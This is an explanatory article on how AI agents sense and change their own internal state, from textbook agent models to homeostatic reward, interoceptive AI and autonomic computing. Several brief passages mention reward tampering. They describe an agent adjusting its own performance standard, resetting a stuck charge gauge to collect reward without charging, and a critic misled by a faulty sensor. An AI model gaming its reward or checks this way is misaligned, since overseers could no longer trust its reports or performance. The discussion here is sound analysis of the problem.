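# Agents that sense and change themselves: internal sensors, internal actuators and self-monitoring in AI

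## What is the agent-environment model, and what does it leave out?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Thermostats, chess programs, delivery robots and language models that edit files all fit this description. Textbooks draw the agent and its environment as two boxes joined by two arrows. One arrow shows information passing from the environment to the agent through sensors, and the other shows actions passing from the agent to the environment through actuators. This agent-environment model underlies much of the theory of planning and of learning by reward.

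The agent-environment model mainly describes how an agent interacts with the world outside it. But a working machine also has a battery that drains, sensors that break, a memory that fills up and a program that takes time to run. Researchers have therefore extended the model so that an agent can also read and change parts of itself. An internal sensor is any channel that gives an agent's decision process information about the agent's own parts or processing, and an internal actuator is any channel through which the decision process changes them.

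### The textbook definitions

*Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2010), gives the standard definitions. Anything counts as an agent if we can describe it as using sensors to perceive its environment and actuators to act on it. A person has eyes and ears as sensors, and hands and a vocal tract as actuators. A program senses keystrokes, file contents and network packets, and acts by writing files or sending packets. A percept is what the agent perceives at one instant, and the percept sequence is the complete history of its percepts.

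The agent function describes behaviour by mapping every percept sequence to an action:

f : P* → A

Here P is the set of possible percepts, P* the set of all finite sequences of them, and A the set of actions. An observer could in principle compile this function as a table by recording the agent's response to every possible sequence. The agent program is the code that produces the behaviour. It receives only the current percept at each step, so any information it uses from earlier percepts must be stored in memory. The program runs on an architecture, which is a computing device with physical sensors and actuators. This gives the formula "agent = architecture + program".

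On this account, a rational agent picks the action it expects to score best on a performance measure, given its percepts so far and its built-in knowledge. Russell and Norvig insist that the measure should be based on states of the environment, not the agent, since an agent graded on its own opinion could get a perfect score by deluding itself. This is a sensible reason not to score agents on their self-assessment, but it doesn't rule out building agents that assess themselves.

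### The two-square vacuum world

Their running example is a robot vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. Its percept has two parts, the square it occupies and whether that square is dirty, so there are four possible percepts: [A, Clean], [A, Dirty], [B, Clean] and [B, Dirty]. The robot can move left, move right, suck or do nothing. One simple agent function is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. A table listing this function's action for every percept sequence in a lifetime of T percepts has 4 + 4² + … + 4ᵀ rows, which is 1,398,100 for T = 10. A program for the same function needs only three lines: if the square is dirty, return Suck; if the location is A, return Right; if it is B, return Left.

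If the robot starts in A and both squares are dirty, it perceives [A, Dirty] and sucks, perceives [A, Clean] and moves right, then perceives [B, Dirty] and sucks. From then on it shuttles between two clean squares. If the performance measure awards a point for each clean square after each action, a run of 1,000 steps scores 1,998 out of a conceivable 2,000. No other agent can expect to do better, as long as clean squares stay clean, the sensors are accurate and moving carries no penalty.

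If the same robot loses one point per move, however, it does badly. It makes 998 moves and ends with 1,000 points, whereas an agent that stopped after cleaning both squares would end with 1,997. To know when to stop, the robot needs memory, which the three-line program lacks. The percept [B, Clean] is the same whether A is clean or dirty, so the robot must remember having cleaned A.

Russell and Norvig call this memory internal state, and it divides their simplest agent type from the more capable ones:

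- A simple reflex agent acts on the current percept alone.
- A model-based reflex agent keeps an internal state. It updates that state from the old state, its last action, the new percept and a model of how the world changes and what its actions do.
- A goal-based agent adds a description of desirable situations and considers where each action would lead.
- A utility-based agent attaches a number to each outcome and chooses the action with the highest expected value.

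The term "internal state" is confusing for anyone interested in self-monitoring, because the robot's record that square A is clean is stored inside the robot but describes the floor. In their pseudocode, Russell and Norvig describe the variable as the agent's conception of the state of the world. They admit an exception for the destination of an automated taxi driving home, which is an aspect of the taxi, since another taxi in exactly the same place could be heading elsewhere. Yet a passenger or a designer supplies that destination, and the taxi does not discover it by examining itself.

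A less obvious exception is the agent's model of what its actions do. When it rains, a goal-based taxi can update its estimate of how well its brakes work. That estimate combines the condition of the road with the condition of the brakes, and the program does not need to separate them.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, describes the same loop in different terms. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto (2018) divide time into discrete steps. At step t the agent receives the state Sₜ and selects an action Aₜ. One step later it receives a reward Rₜ₊₁, a single number, and enters a new state Sₜ₊₁. The function p(s′, r | s, a) gives the probability of next state s′ and reward r after action a in state s. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability that the agent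 chooses a in s. The agent aims to maximise the expected sum of its rewards over time, often with later rewards discounted.

The state must have the Markov property, meaning that it includes everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. Often an agent receives only an observation, which may be a partial or noisy reading of the state and is close to what Russell and Norvig mean by a percept. In the vacuum world, the full state consists of the robot's location and whether each of the two squares is dirty, which gives eight possible states. The robot observes only its location and whether the square beneath it is dirty.

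### The same robot with a battery, a fallible sensor and a slow planner

The same robot could work in a flat with several rooms. In this version, it runs on a battery, its dust sensor can fail, and it finds its way with a route planner that may take a minute to finish. Its percepts are still a location and either Clean or Dirty.

| Two conditions the robot may be in | Percept in both | Sensible action in each |
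|---|---|---|
| Battery at 80%, or at 3% | [A, Clean] | Carry on; return to the charger |
| Dust sensor working, or stuck on Clean | [A, Clean] | Move on; suck anyway and call for repair |
| Planner about to finish, or a minute from finishing | [A, Clean] | Wait for the plan; take a simpler route |

Since the agent function assigns one action to each percept sequence, the robot cannot respond differently to two conditions that produce the same sequence.

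The battery is the easiest of these to fix, because a charge reading can be added to the percept. Russell and Norvig's taxi has engine, fuel and electrical sensors, and their later chapter *Robotics* has a separate class of sensors for a robot's internal configuration. Sutton and Barto go further with a can-collecting robot whose entire state is its charge level, high or low. At either level it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and at the low level it can also recharge. Searching on a low charge drains the battery with probability 1 − β. The robot then has to be rescued and receives a reward of −3, compared with 1 for each can it collects.

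So the formalism can represent a battery, but the charge is one more variable in the state the agent receives from the environment, with nothing to mark it as a fact about the agent. If the state omits the charge, it is no longer Markov, because whether the vacuum robot's next Suck will work depends on the charge.

A failed dust sensor is harder to detect, because the readings that might reveal the fault come from the sensor itself. A sensor stuck on Clean gives the same sequence of readings as a working one in a spotless flat. Russell and Norvig cover such faults only in their exercises, where they ask how an agent should behave if its bump sensor stops working, and what changes if the dirt sensor is wrong 10% of the time.

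Prior knowledge can help the robot work out whether its sensor is stuck. In another of their variants, each clean square has a 10% chance of becoming dirty at each step. A robot that shuttles between A and B returns to each square after two steps, so a working sensor will read Clean on a return visit with probability 0.9² = 0.81, while a stuck sensor will read Clean every time. Suppose the designer has also built in the knowledge that one sensor in a thousand is stuck. After n return visits that all read Clean, the odds that this sensor is stuck are (1/999) × (1/0.81)ⁿ, which gives a probability of about 6% after 20 visits and 82% after 40.

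The robot has then learned something about itself without an internal sensor, but only because somebody gave it a hypothesis about its own parts in advance. David Poole and Alan Mackworth (2023) allow for this in *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of their AI textbook, by including prior knowledge about the agent and its environment among the agent's inputs. They add that nothing can affect what an agent does unless it affects at least one of those inputs.

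The slow planner raises a different difficulty, because f : P* → A has no term for the time that the computation takes. Russell and Norvig account for this time through the environment. If the world can change during deliberation, they count an agent that hasn't yet decided as having decided to do nothing. One of their exercises asks whether doubling the speed of the machine, with the program unchanged, changes the agent function. It should not in a static world, provided that the program ignores the clock, but it can in a flat where people open and shut doors, since the faster robot may be through a doorway while the slower one is still planning.

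The planner's speed therefore affects the robot's behaviour but never appears in its percepts. Poole and Mackworth observe in *Agent Design Space* that there is little use in spending ten minutes working out what was best ten minutes ago. They distinguish perfect rationality, which ignores computational limits, from bounded rationality, in which the agent chooses the best action it can find within those limits. To stop its planner in time, a robot needs some information about how the planning is going.

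### The learning agent

Russell and Norvig's learning agent is a partial exception, because some of its components act on the others. The performance element, which they had previously treated as the whole agent, takes in percepts and chooses actions. A critic judges the results against a performance standard, and a learning element uses that feedback to alter the performance element. A problem generator suggests actions that may be worse in the short run but will bring new information.

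In their example, the taxi makes a quick left turn across three lanes of traffic, and the critic observes other drivers swearing. The learning element forms a rule that the turn was a bad action and installs the rule in the performance element. The problem generator might suggest testing the brakes on different road surfaces.

The agent therefore already has one component that changes another, which comes close to an internal actuator. Its internal sensing is weaker, because the critic observes the world and the design doesn't require it to inspect how the performance element reached a choice or how long the choice took. The critic also relies on the same percepts as the performance element. If the vacuum robot has a learning element that cuts back visits to squares that are usually clean, and its dust sensor sticks on Clean, the critic will give excellent feedback while the robot learns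 to stop cleaning.

Russell and Norvig say the performance standard must stay fixed. They recommend thinking of it as outside the agent altogether, because the agent must not adjust it to suit its own behaviour.

### Body and controller

Poole and Mackworth, in *Agents and Environments*, make explicit a boundary that the two-box picture hides. They divide an agent into a body and a controller. The body contains the sensors, which convert stimuli into percepts, and the actuators, which convert commands into actions. The controller receives percepts from the body and sends commands back to it. It also maintains a belief state, meaning everything that it has remembered, and two functions describe how it works:

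sₜ₊₁ = remember(sₜ, pₜ)

cₜ = command(sₜ, pₜ)

Here s is the belief state, p is the percept and c is the command. The dust sensor is now inside the agent but outside the controller, which has access only to the sensor's output. An action can also differ from its command. A controller may command movement due east at one metre per second, and the body may move at only about that speed and in roughly that direction. Poole and Mackworth say that sensors can be noisy, unreliable or broken, and that actuators are often slow and unreliable. The body can also act without the controller, as when someone presses a robot's stop button.

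The controller treats the body and the environment as one. A dead wheel motor and a slippery floor can therefore look alike to the vacuum robot's controller, because in both cases it sends Right and the location stays the same. For this reason, some researchers describe the parts of an agent that its decision-maker has to sense and influence as an internal environment.

The belief state can hold information about the agent itself, such as its intentions or its place in a list of instructions, but new information enters only through p. The controller can't determine how long the last call to the command function took, or whether a stored value has become corrupted, unless it receives that information as a percept or can infer it from other percepts.

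The vacuum robot cannot sense itself or act on itself. Its percepts do not include its charge level, the health of its dust sensor or the planner's progress. Its only actions are Left, Right, Suck and doing nothing, and none of them recalibrates a sensor, interrupts the planner or replaces a faulty rule. These are the two gaps the extensions have to fill, and Pattie Maes covers both in *Computational reflection*, where she defines reflection as the activity of a system that reasons about itself and may thereby affect itself.

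## Where does the agent end and its environment begin?

Poole and Mackworth place a robot's sensors and motors inside the agent but outside its controller. In reinforcement learning, the main boundary is in nearly the same place, but "agent" means only the decision-maker. Sutton and Barto's general rule in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to its environment. A robot's motors, linkages and sensing hardware are usually part of the environment, as are a person's muscles, skeleton and sense organs.

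The word "arbitrarily" matters because the vacuum robot can affect its battery by driving to the charger, but it cannot set the charge to 80% just by deciding to. It can choose freely whether to send the command Left or Right, so the command belongs to the agent, while the turning of the wheels belongs to the environment. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not its knowledge, so the battery would still be outside the agent even if the program had a perfect model of it.

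Sutton and Barto also apply the rule to rewards. Natural and artificial learners presumably compute their rewards somewhere inside their bodies, but the reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to set it at will. On this account, an animal's reward system is part of its environment even though it is inside the animal's head. Russell and Norvig kept the agent from changing its performance standard for the same reason.

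The rule makes sense for designing a learning algorithm, but it puts the robot's body in the same category as the room, so it doesn't help someone who wants to know what a machine can find out about itself.

### An environment inside the organism

Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, kept this boundary and added another further out, dividing the environment into internal and external parts. The external environment sends sensations to the internal environment, which turns them into states and rewards for the agent. The agent sends back decisions, which the internal environment turns into actions on the external environment. The internal environment also contains the critic, which computes reward. Their diagram labels the agent and the internal environment together as the "organism".

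In this view, a pat on the head can still be rewarding, but only because the internal environment converts the touch into a reward signal. Barto and Şimşek, in *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*, list blood sugar, core temperature, memories and accumulated knowledge among the things an animal's critic monitors besides external events. The vacuum robot's internal environment would include the battery, the motors, the dust sensor and the routine that scores its cleaning. The control program would be the agent, and the whole robot would be the organism.

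In a later article also called *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues say that redrawing the boundary does not materially change the theory. The agent still receives states and rewards and sends out choices, so the same learning algorithms apply, but the interpretation changes. Every reward now comes from the internal environment, so a reward for eating can't be told apart from a reward for satisfying curiosity by where it originates. Barto and Şimşek instead distinguish the two kinds by purpose. In their terms, a designer writes an extrinsic reward function for one particular problem and an intrinsic one to help with learning across a wide class of problems.

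### The playroom experiment

Chentanez, Barto and Singh wanted a critic that would not have to be rebuilt for each new task, and tested one in a simulated playroom. Their agent has an eye, a hand and a visual marker, and senses only the objects under them. The room contains a light switch, a ball, a bell, a block that turns music on, a block that turns it off, and a toy monkey. The monkey cries out if the bell rings while the music is playing and the room is dark.

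The designers told the agent in advance that changes in light and sound are salient. The first time a salient event occurs, the agent begins to learn a skill for bringing it about, together with a model that predicts whether the skill will succeed. The critic then pays an intrinsic reward each time the event happens:

rⁱ = τ [1 − P(s′ | s)]

Here P(s′ | s) is the model's prediction, made in state s, that the skill will end in the state s′ where the event occurs. It is a probability discounted for delay, and τ is a positive constant. The reward is proportional to the error in the prediction, so a prediction of 0.1 gives a reward of 0.9τ and a prediction of 0.95 gives 0.05τ. The agent repeats a new effect while its model is poor, then moves on as the model improves and the reward shrinks.

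Switching on the light has the same effect on the room the fiftieth time as the first, so the fall in reward comes from a change in the agent's own model. The critic in effect gives the decision process information about the agent's learning. The reward is therefore a crude internal sensor, though the information arrives as a single number, already added to any reward for the task.

In the main test, agents received extrinsic reward only for making the monkey cry out, which takes 14 actions. The agent must turn on the light to see the colours of the blocks, find and press the blue one to start the music, go back and turn off the light, place its marker on the bell, and kick the ball at it. Chentanez and colleagues compared an agent that received only this extrinsic reward with one that also had the intrinsic reward mechanism. Their graph of results, averaged over 100 runs, shows a clear advantage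 for the second agent.

But the agent with intrinsic reward also built up reusable skills, so the two agents differed in more than their rewards. Barto and Şimşek separated these factors by comparing three agents. One used only basic actions, another learned skills without intrinsic reward, and the third had both. The skills produced a large gain. Adding intrinsic reward did not improve performance, and weighting it heavily slowed learning.

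A simpler version of the task, with one salient event and 50 repetitions, gave similar results. Intrinsic reward improved performance slightly at most, and performance fell as τ rose. Barto and Şimşek found that the agent kept valuing certain actions long after the reward for them had disappeared. They also tried rewarding improvements in the skill models instead of prediction errors, which helped early in learning but distracted the agent later. They argue that a single task is the wrong test because intrinsic reward is meant to build skills for many future tasks, which may be right, though the experiment does not show it.

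A later foraging experiment gives a better reason to keep useful information in the internal environment. Singh and colleagues simulated a bird looking for worms in a grid of three dead-end corridors. The bird could see a worm only from the same square, and each time it ate one, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird's planning algorithm relied on the false assumption that its current observation contained all the relevant information. Its internal environment recorded how recently it had taken each action in each place, and the reward could include a bonus of 1 − 1/c for taking an action it had last taken in the same place c steps earlier.

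| Reward | Mean worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| For eating only | 1.1 |
| None, so behaviour was random | 60.5 |
| Best combination of eating and the recency bonus | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating usually got stuck, because its model predicted food where it had eaten before. Random behaviour is a fairer baseline, and the bird with the recency bonus still ate nearly seven times as many worms as a bird acting randomly. The bonus worked by making up for the agent's own state having no memory of where it had just been.

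### Sensing oneself as partial observability

The split can be written as a decision problem by giving the state, the observation and the action two parts each:

sₜ = (xₜ, vₜ), oₜ = (oˣₜ, oᵛₜ), aₜ = (aˣₜ, aᵛₜ)

The external state x includes the robot's location and the dirt on the floor, while the internal state v includes its charge and the health of its dust sensor. A dust reading belongs to oˣ and a battery reading to oᵛ. The action Suck belongs to aˣ, and a command to recalibrate the dust sensor would belong to aᵛ. The robot in the previous section had nothing in oᵛ or aᵛ.

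These labels describe what an observation is meant to measure and what an action is meant to change, but an action can change both internal and external state, and an observation can depend on both. For example, the Suck action cleans the floor and drains the battery, and a dust reading depends on both the floor and the sensor. The dynamics are therefore a joint distribution p(x′, v′ | x, v, a), and the observations follow p(oˣ, oᵛ | x, v).

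Since the agent receives o and not s, this is a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that has to infer the state from incomplete evidence. Such an agent maintains a belief b, which assigns a probability to every possible state. After taking action a and observing o, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ p(o | s′) Σₛ p(s′ | s, a) b(s)

This equation treats v and x the same way. Suppose the robot gives a 20% probability to its battery being low, and its gauge is right 90% of the time. One reading of Low raises the probability to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. A second raises it to 95%, if the gauge's errors are independent and the charge hasn't changed between readings. The calculation would be the same for a robot working out whether a distant room is dirty.

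External actions can also reveal internal facts. Earlier, the robot needed 40 uneventful return visits to become 82% sure that its dust sensor was stuck. It could instead find out with fewer visits by driving to a doormat it knows is dirty. Even if a working sensor misreads one time in ten, each reading of Clean on the mat multiplies the odds of a stuck sensor by ten. If the initial probability is one in a thousand, three such readings raise it to about 50% and four raise it to 91%.

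An agent can therefore sense its own battery or wheels using suitable observations and a model of how those observations depend on its condition, without any special faculty. But the model assumes the robot has unlimited time to update its beliefs, so it still doesn't represent a slow planner. It also leaves out the program that does the updating, so if a memory fault corrupts b, no part of v records the fault. A designer could add the memory that holds b to the internal state, but then some other process would have to estimate that memory's condition.

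### Reward for staying in good condition

The critic can also score an agent's internal state. The mid-twentieth-century psychologist Clark Hull held that bodily deficits create drives such as hunger and thirst, and that reducing a drive reinforces the behaviour that reduced it. Singh and colleagues note that designers of artificial agents commonly borrow this idea by having the machine monitor variables such as fuel or temperature and rewarding it when a drive falls.

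Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin (2014) gave the idea a mathematical form in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. A drive D measures how far the internal state is from its set point, and the reward for a step is the fall in the drive:

rₜ = D(vₜ) − D(vₜ₊₁)

Suppose the robot's charge c is the only internal variable, a full battery (c = 1) is the set point, and the drive is D = (1 − c)². Charging from 0.4 to 0.7 lowers the drive from 0.36 to 0.09 and earns a reward of 0.27. Charging from 0.7 to 1.0 lowers it from 0.09 to 0 and earns 0.09. The same amount of electricity earns three times as much reward when the robot starts with the emptier battery, just as food is worth more to a hungry animal, and the designer doesn't have to write a separate rule for this.

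It might seem that the robot could collect reward by draining its battery and charging it again. But draining from 1.0 to 0.7 costs exactly the 0.09 that the recharge earns. If the agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step, the cost comes first and the cycle makes a loss, which is 0.009 for γ = 0.9 if each half takes one step. More generally, the total discounted reward is

D(v₀) − (1 − γ) Σₜ≥₁ γᵗ⁻¹ D(vₜ)

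The starting condition fixes the first term, so an agent that maximises this reward minimises its future deviations from the set point, giving more weight to those that come sooner.

Drive reduction is a poor account of motivation as a whole. Singh and colleagues recount that hungry rats sometimes explore unfamiliar places instead of eating, and will cross electrified grids to do so. By contrast, the best policy for a robot rewarded only for its charge is to stay on the charger. The critic also depends on a gauge to measure the charge. If the gauge sticks at full, the measured drive is zero and the robot has no reason to recharge. An agent that could reset the gauge could collect its reward without charging at all.

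### Interoceptive AI: what exists and what is proposed

Biologists use the word interoception for an organism's monitoring of its internal condition. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Life-Inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents*, propose that AI agents should have an equivalent. In their proposal, internal and external states have separate dynamics and interact only through boundary states. An animal's skin is such a boundary, because the weather affects core temperature only through it. They would also derive reward from the distance between the internal state and a set point.

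Lee and colleagues hope that a fairly stable internal state could help an agent decide when to explore, and help it learn new things without overwriting old ones. They did not test either idea themselves, and they leave for future work how a deep neural network would use internal states to control exploration. They also acknowledge that their agents would remain somewhat artificial, because a designer can choose the set points, which in an animal come from evolution and learning.

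Parts of the idea have existed for some time. Lee and colleagues cite aerospace health-management systems, which track structural fatigue and detect faults, and robots whose artificial hormones can, for example, make them tolerate a larger energy deficit when energy is plentiful around them. In simulations of homeostatic reinforcement learning, agents have learned to look for food when their energy is low. But these are separate mechanisms for particular tasks, and they don't test the combined framework.

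Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, gives more detailed equations. The agent has a vector v of internal variables, such as energy, actuator strain and uncertainty, each with a preferred range. The reward subtracts a penalty for leaving those ranges:

r = r_task − λ c(v)

Here c(v) adds up the weighted deviations and λ sets how much they count. Subtracting this penalty doesn't guarantee that severe internal instability will outweigh success at the task, though Candia-Rivera suggests that it may. Suppose that cleaning a square earns one point, that λ is 10, and that c(v) is the squared shortfall below a 20% charge. At a charge of 5% the penalty is 10 × 0.15² = 0.225 per step, so a step that cleans a square still earns a net 0.775 points. To prevent this, the designer needs a hard limit or a much larger λ. The framework does call for hard limits elsewhere, in the layer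 that chooses between its modules.

The internal variables can also change how the agent chooses. In Candia-Rivera's version, the probability of an action with value Q is proportional to exp(Q / T), where the "temperature" T depends on v. If two actions are worth 2 and 1, the agent picks the better one 73% of the time at T = 1, 98% at T = 0.25 and 56% at T = 4. A deteriorating internal state could lower T and make the agent cautious, or raise T and make it search more widely. Candia-Rivera cites biological precedents for both, so the designer has to decide which one a given machine needs.

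The framework has three modules: one keeps internal variables within their ranges, another anticipates trouble, and the third explores. Candia-Rivera's main prediction is that all three together will outperform any one or two of them on tasks that require stability, adaptation and exploration at once. The proposed test compares seven agent designs, covering each module alone, each pair, and the full set. If the full set did no better than the best pair, the argument for an integrated architecture would be much weaker, even if a battery penalty proved useful on its own.

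### Is the boundary only the modeller's choice?

All of this assumes that we can tell which variables are internal. *INTERO*, a formal vocabulary for robot self-sensing presented by Maimon, Wald and colleagues in December 2025, offers a statistical test. A set of boundary variables must form a Markov blanket around the internal variables, meaning that once the boundary values are known, the external variables provide no further information about the internal ones. In the paper's example, the temperature of a robot's outer shell separates the temperature of its processor from that of the room, even if nobody measures the shell.

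The test is precise, but it needs a list of variables and a model of how they depend on each other. Suppose the robot has a fan that draws air from the room across its processor. The shell temperature then no longer separates the processor from the room, and the modeller has to add the incoming air to the boundary. Maimon and colleagues point out that a set of variables can have many Markov blankets. A modeller can therefore use the statistics to check that a proposed boundary works, but not to single out one boundary as the edge of the robot.

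David Abel and colleagues (2025) make a more general objection in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They consider four properties that philosophers have proposed as essential to an agent: having a boundary with its surroundings, being the source of its own actions, having goals, and adapting its behaviour. They argue that judging whether a system has any of these properties requires prior commitments that the system itself does not settle, such as where to draw the boundary. They conclude that whether something is an agent depends on the reference frame. If so, what counts as internal to an agent must also depend on the frame.

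The choice of boundary also affects the values assigned to states. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions And The Agent-environment Boundary*, considers a pre-processing step that one researcher treats as part of the agent and another as part of the environment. Suppose the vacuum robot has a circuit that reports any charge above 30% as High. If the circuit belongs to the agent, charges of 80% and 40% are different states and may have different values, say 10 and 6. If it belongs to the environment, both charges are the same state, High, which has a single value. That value is 8 if the policy is the same in both cases and the two charges are equally common. The two researchers can therefore assign different values to the same machine in the same situation.

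Jiang responds by analysing a standard learning algorithm, fitted Q-iteration, using assumptions and guarantees that stay the same wherever the boundary falls. This suggests that the objection has a limit, because the boundary can be a choice without every claim about the machine being one. A robot that returns to its charger at 3% battery does so wherever anyone draws the boundary. Once someone has specified the robot and its decision-maker, whether the battery gauge tracks the battery's charge is also a matter of fact.

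Sutton and Barto accept that the boundary moves with the purpose of the analysis. A complicated robot may contain several agents, they observe, and the decisions of a high-level one may be part of the state that a lower-level one faces. The vacuum robot allows at least three descriptions:

| Part | The agent is the whole robot | The agent is the control program | The agent is a routine that supervises the planner |
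|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt on the floor | External environment | External environment | External environment |
| Battery, motors and dust sensor | Agent | Internal environment | Internal environment |
| Route planner | Agent | Agent | Internal environment |
| Supervising routine | Agent | Agent | Agent |

For self-monitoring, it matters most which side of the boundary the planner is on. If a separate routine can observe and interrupt the planner but cannot dictate its results, the planner is part of that routine's environment by Sutton and Barto's condition. The boundary may also move over time. Gupta (2024) suggests in *The Agent-Environment Boundary* that the distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent gains control and understanding of its environment.

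"Internal" is therefore relative to both a machine and a decision-maker within it. If this is ignored, a machine can be made to count as self-monitoring just by relabelling its parts. For example, if the charging dock counts as part of the robot, a signal that the dock has power becomes internal sensing, even though the hardware and code are unchanged. To compare how well two designs monitor themselves, we have to draw the boundaries the same way for both.

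## What counts as an internal sensor or an internal actuator?

After drawing a boundary around a machine and its decision-maker, we can list the channels that connect the two. *Architectural Aspects of Self-Aware and Self-Expressive Computing Systems* (Lewis, Chandra and colleagues, 2015) sorts these channels into four kinds as part of a reference architecture, a general template that engineers adapt to particular systems.

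| | Sensors | Actuators |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Temperature and battery sensors, position sensors on a robot's limbs | Throttling the processor, adjusting a camera's zoom |
| External | Light sensors, cameras, microphones | Radio transmitters, loudspeakers |

The architecture has two groups of processes between the sensors and the actuators. Self-awareness processes turn sensor data into models, and self-expression processes use those models to choose commands. "Self-expression" here means behaviour based on what the system has learned about itself and its surroundings.

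The zoom example is a little odd because zooming in changes part of the machine but produces a different picture of the room. An internal action can therefore change an external sensor's output.

Lewis and colleagues also point out that a system has direct access to its own actions but may still need sensors to observe an internal action's effect. Suppose the vacuum robot's processor is overheating and the program orders it to run at half speed. The program immediately has a record of the order, but that doesn't show that the processor has cooled. The fan may be blocked, or the heat may be coming from the motor next to the processor. The robot needs a temperature reading a minute later, just as it needs a location reading to find out whether the command Right moved it.

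### Private and public self-awareness

*A Survey of Self-Awareness and Its Application in Computing Systems* (Lewis, Chandra and colleagues) traces a distinction between private and public self-awareness to psychology. A person's private self-awareness covers things nobody else can observe directly, such as hunger or a headache. Public self-awareness covers how the person appears to others and affects them.

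In the engineering version, private self-awareness is a system's ability to gain knowledge from internal phenomena, as when a robot detects that its brush is worn. This requires internal sensors. Public self-awareness is the system's ability to gain knowledge from external phenomena, including its effect on its surroundings and its role in them, as when a robot learns that people lift it out of doorways.

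In both cases, the system must be able to keep obtaining the knowledge while it runs. Lewis and colleagues don't count a system as self-aware if a designer supplied its self-knowledge and the system can't update it. By this standard, the vacuum robot isn't self-aware if it only has a built-in figure that one dust sensor in a thousand is stuck, but it is if it revises that figure after each visit.

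They also describe five levels of self-awareness, adapted from the psychologist Ulric Neisser. At each of the first four levels, the vacuum robot could be aware of its surroundings, itself, or both, but the fifth is always private, meaning it concerns only the robot itself.

| Level | What the system can learn | Public example | Private example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulus awareness | What is acting on it now | This square is dirty | The charge is 15% |
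| Interaction awareness | What its actions bring about | The dog leaves when the robot enters | Full suction heats the motor |
| Time awareness | What has happened and what is likely to happen | The kitchen gets dirty after dinner | The battery drains faster than it did last year |
| Goal awareness | Its current goals, preferences and constraints | The household wants the hall clean by nine | It must keep 20% of its charge in reserve |
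| Meta-self-awareness | How its own awareness processes are working | None | Forecasting dirt uses more charge than it saves |

The original two-square robot reaches the lowest level by responding to dirt, even though it has no internal sensor, so in this literature "self-aware" can describe a simple reflex agent. The private column matters more for self-monitoring than the level does.

A goal-aware system can reason about its goal. In *Architecting Self-aware Software Systems*, Faniyi, Lewis and colleagues distinguish this kind of goal from one that is only implicit in a system's design. The three-line vacuum program is designed to clean the floor, but nothing in it represents that goal. If the owner wants only the hall cleaned today, someone has to rewrite the program. A goal-aware robot could take in the new goal and change its route.

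Meta-self-awareness lets a system change or switch off its other forms of awareness. Faniyi and colleagues give the example of a system that finds its complex time-series modelling isn't worth the overhead and stops doing it. The robot could likewise stop forecasting dirt and go back to checking each room.

### The cloud-computing case study

Lewis and colleagues tried the framework on a problem in cloud computing. An application needs several services, and for each one it can choose among providers that do the same job. The providers offer different levels of quality at changing prices, and many applications compete for them. Each application has only a local view of the market, and its requirements may change.

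The design gave each application a component with four of the five levels, leaving out meta-self-awareness:

- For stimulus awareness, it observed user requests in three classes of service: low, medium and high.
- For time awareness, it stored ratings of how well each provider had delivered the quality it promised.
- For interaction awareness, it used the same store to record how providers and classes of user had interacted.
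- For goal awareness, it used a utility function to pick out promising providers.

Faniyi and colleagues give the utility function as U = w + k × price, where w depends on the class of service and k sets the sensitivity to price. They describe two strategies for the final choice, picking the cheapest provider or picking a random one within budget, with a trade-off between the cost of a service and the time needed to select it. Neither the formula nor the strategies include the stored ratings, so the example doesn't show how a provider's record of broken promises would change the decision.

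Lewis and colleagues evaluated the design with the architecture tradeoff analysis method, in which reviewers work through scenarios to find risky design decisions. They compared their system with one based on an older three-layer architecture and concluded that theirs coped better with changing goals, workloads and services. They identified three trade-offs involving adaptability in their system (communication load, the cost of scaling and the accuracy of service selection) and two in the older design. They also found that their system might have more communication overhead, because its self-aware nodes have to exchange data.

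This was a qualitative review by the system's designers. Finding a third trade-off may help an engineer avoid a mistake, but it doesn't show that the finished system would choose better providers or fail less often. The case study supports using the four kinds of channel and the five levels as a checklist for designers, but it didn't measure how much self-awareness improves performance.

### Sensors and effectors attached to software

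Engineers had already built sensors and actuators for software under the name autonomic computing. IBM introduced the term in 2001 for computer systems that manage themselves, by analogy with the part of the nervous system that regulates heart rate and body temperature without conscious attention. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart and Chess (2003) call the basic unit of such a system an autonomic element. It consists of a managed element, such as a database, printer or processor, and an autonomic manager that monitors and controls the managed element.

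The manager runs a loop known as MAPE-K, for monitor, analyse, plan, execute and knowledge. Huebscher and McCann (2008), in *A survey of Autonomic Computing*, give a sample rule for a group of web servers: if response times exceed two seconds on 95% of them, and spare resources are available, activate more servers. A manager could apply the rule as follows:

1. Monitor: sensors report response times, and the manager organises them into a symptom, in this case that the servers are slow.
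2. Analyse: the manager compares the symptom with its rule and decides that something needs to change.
3. Plan: it works out how many servers to add and in what order.
4. Execute: it sends the commands through effectors, the usual word for actuators in this field.

All four steps share the knowledge, which includes the rules and often a model of how the components fit together.

*The Autonomic Computing Architecture* (Telford, 2004) describes IBM's standard interface between a manager and a resource. The sensor lets the manager request details or the resource send a notification. The effector lets the manager issue a command or the resource request a change. Under one example policy for a certain type of server, when the manager receives a notice that an application has stopped, it checks whether a related service is running and, if so, restarts the application.

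Huebscher and McCann observe that MAPE-K resembles Russell and Norvig's agent, with the managed element in place of the environment. If the managed element is a set of web servers, for example, the servers are outside the manager but inside the autonomic element. Kephart and Chess expected the distinction between manager and managed element to eventually become merely conceptual or disappear.

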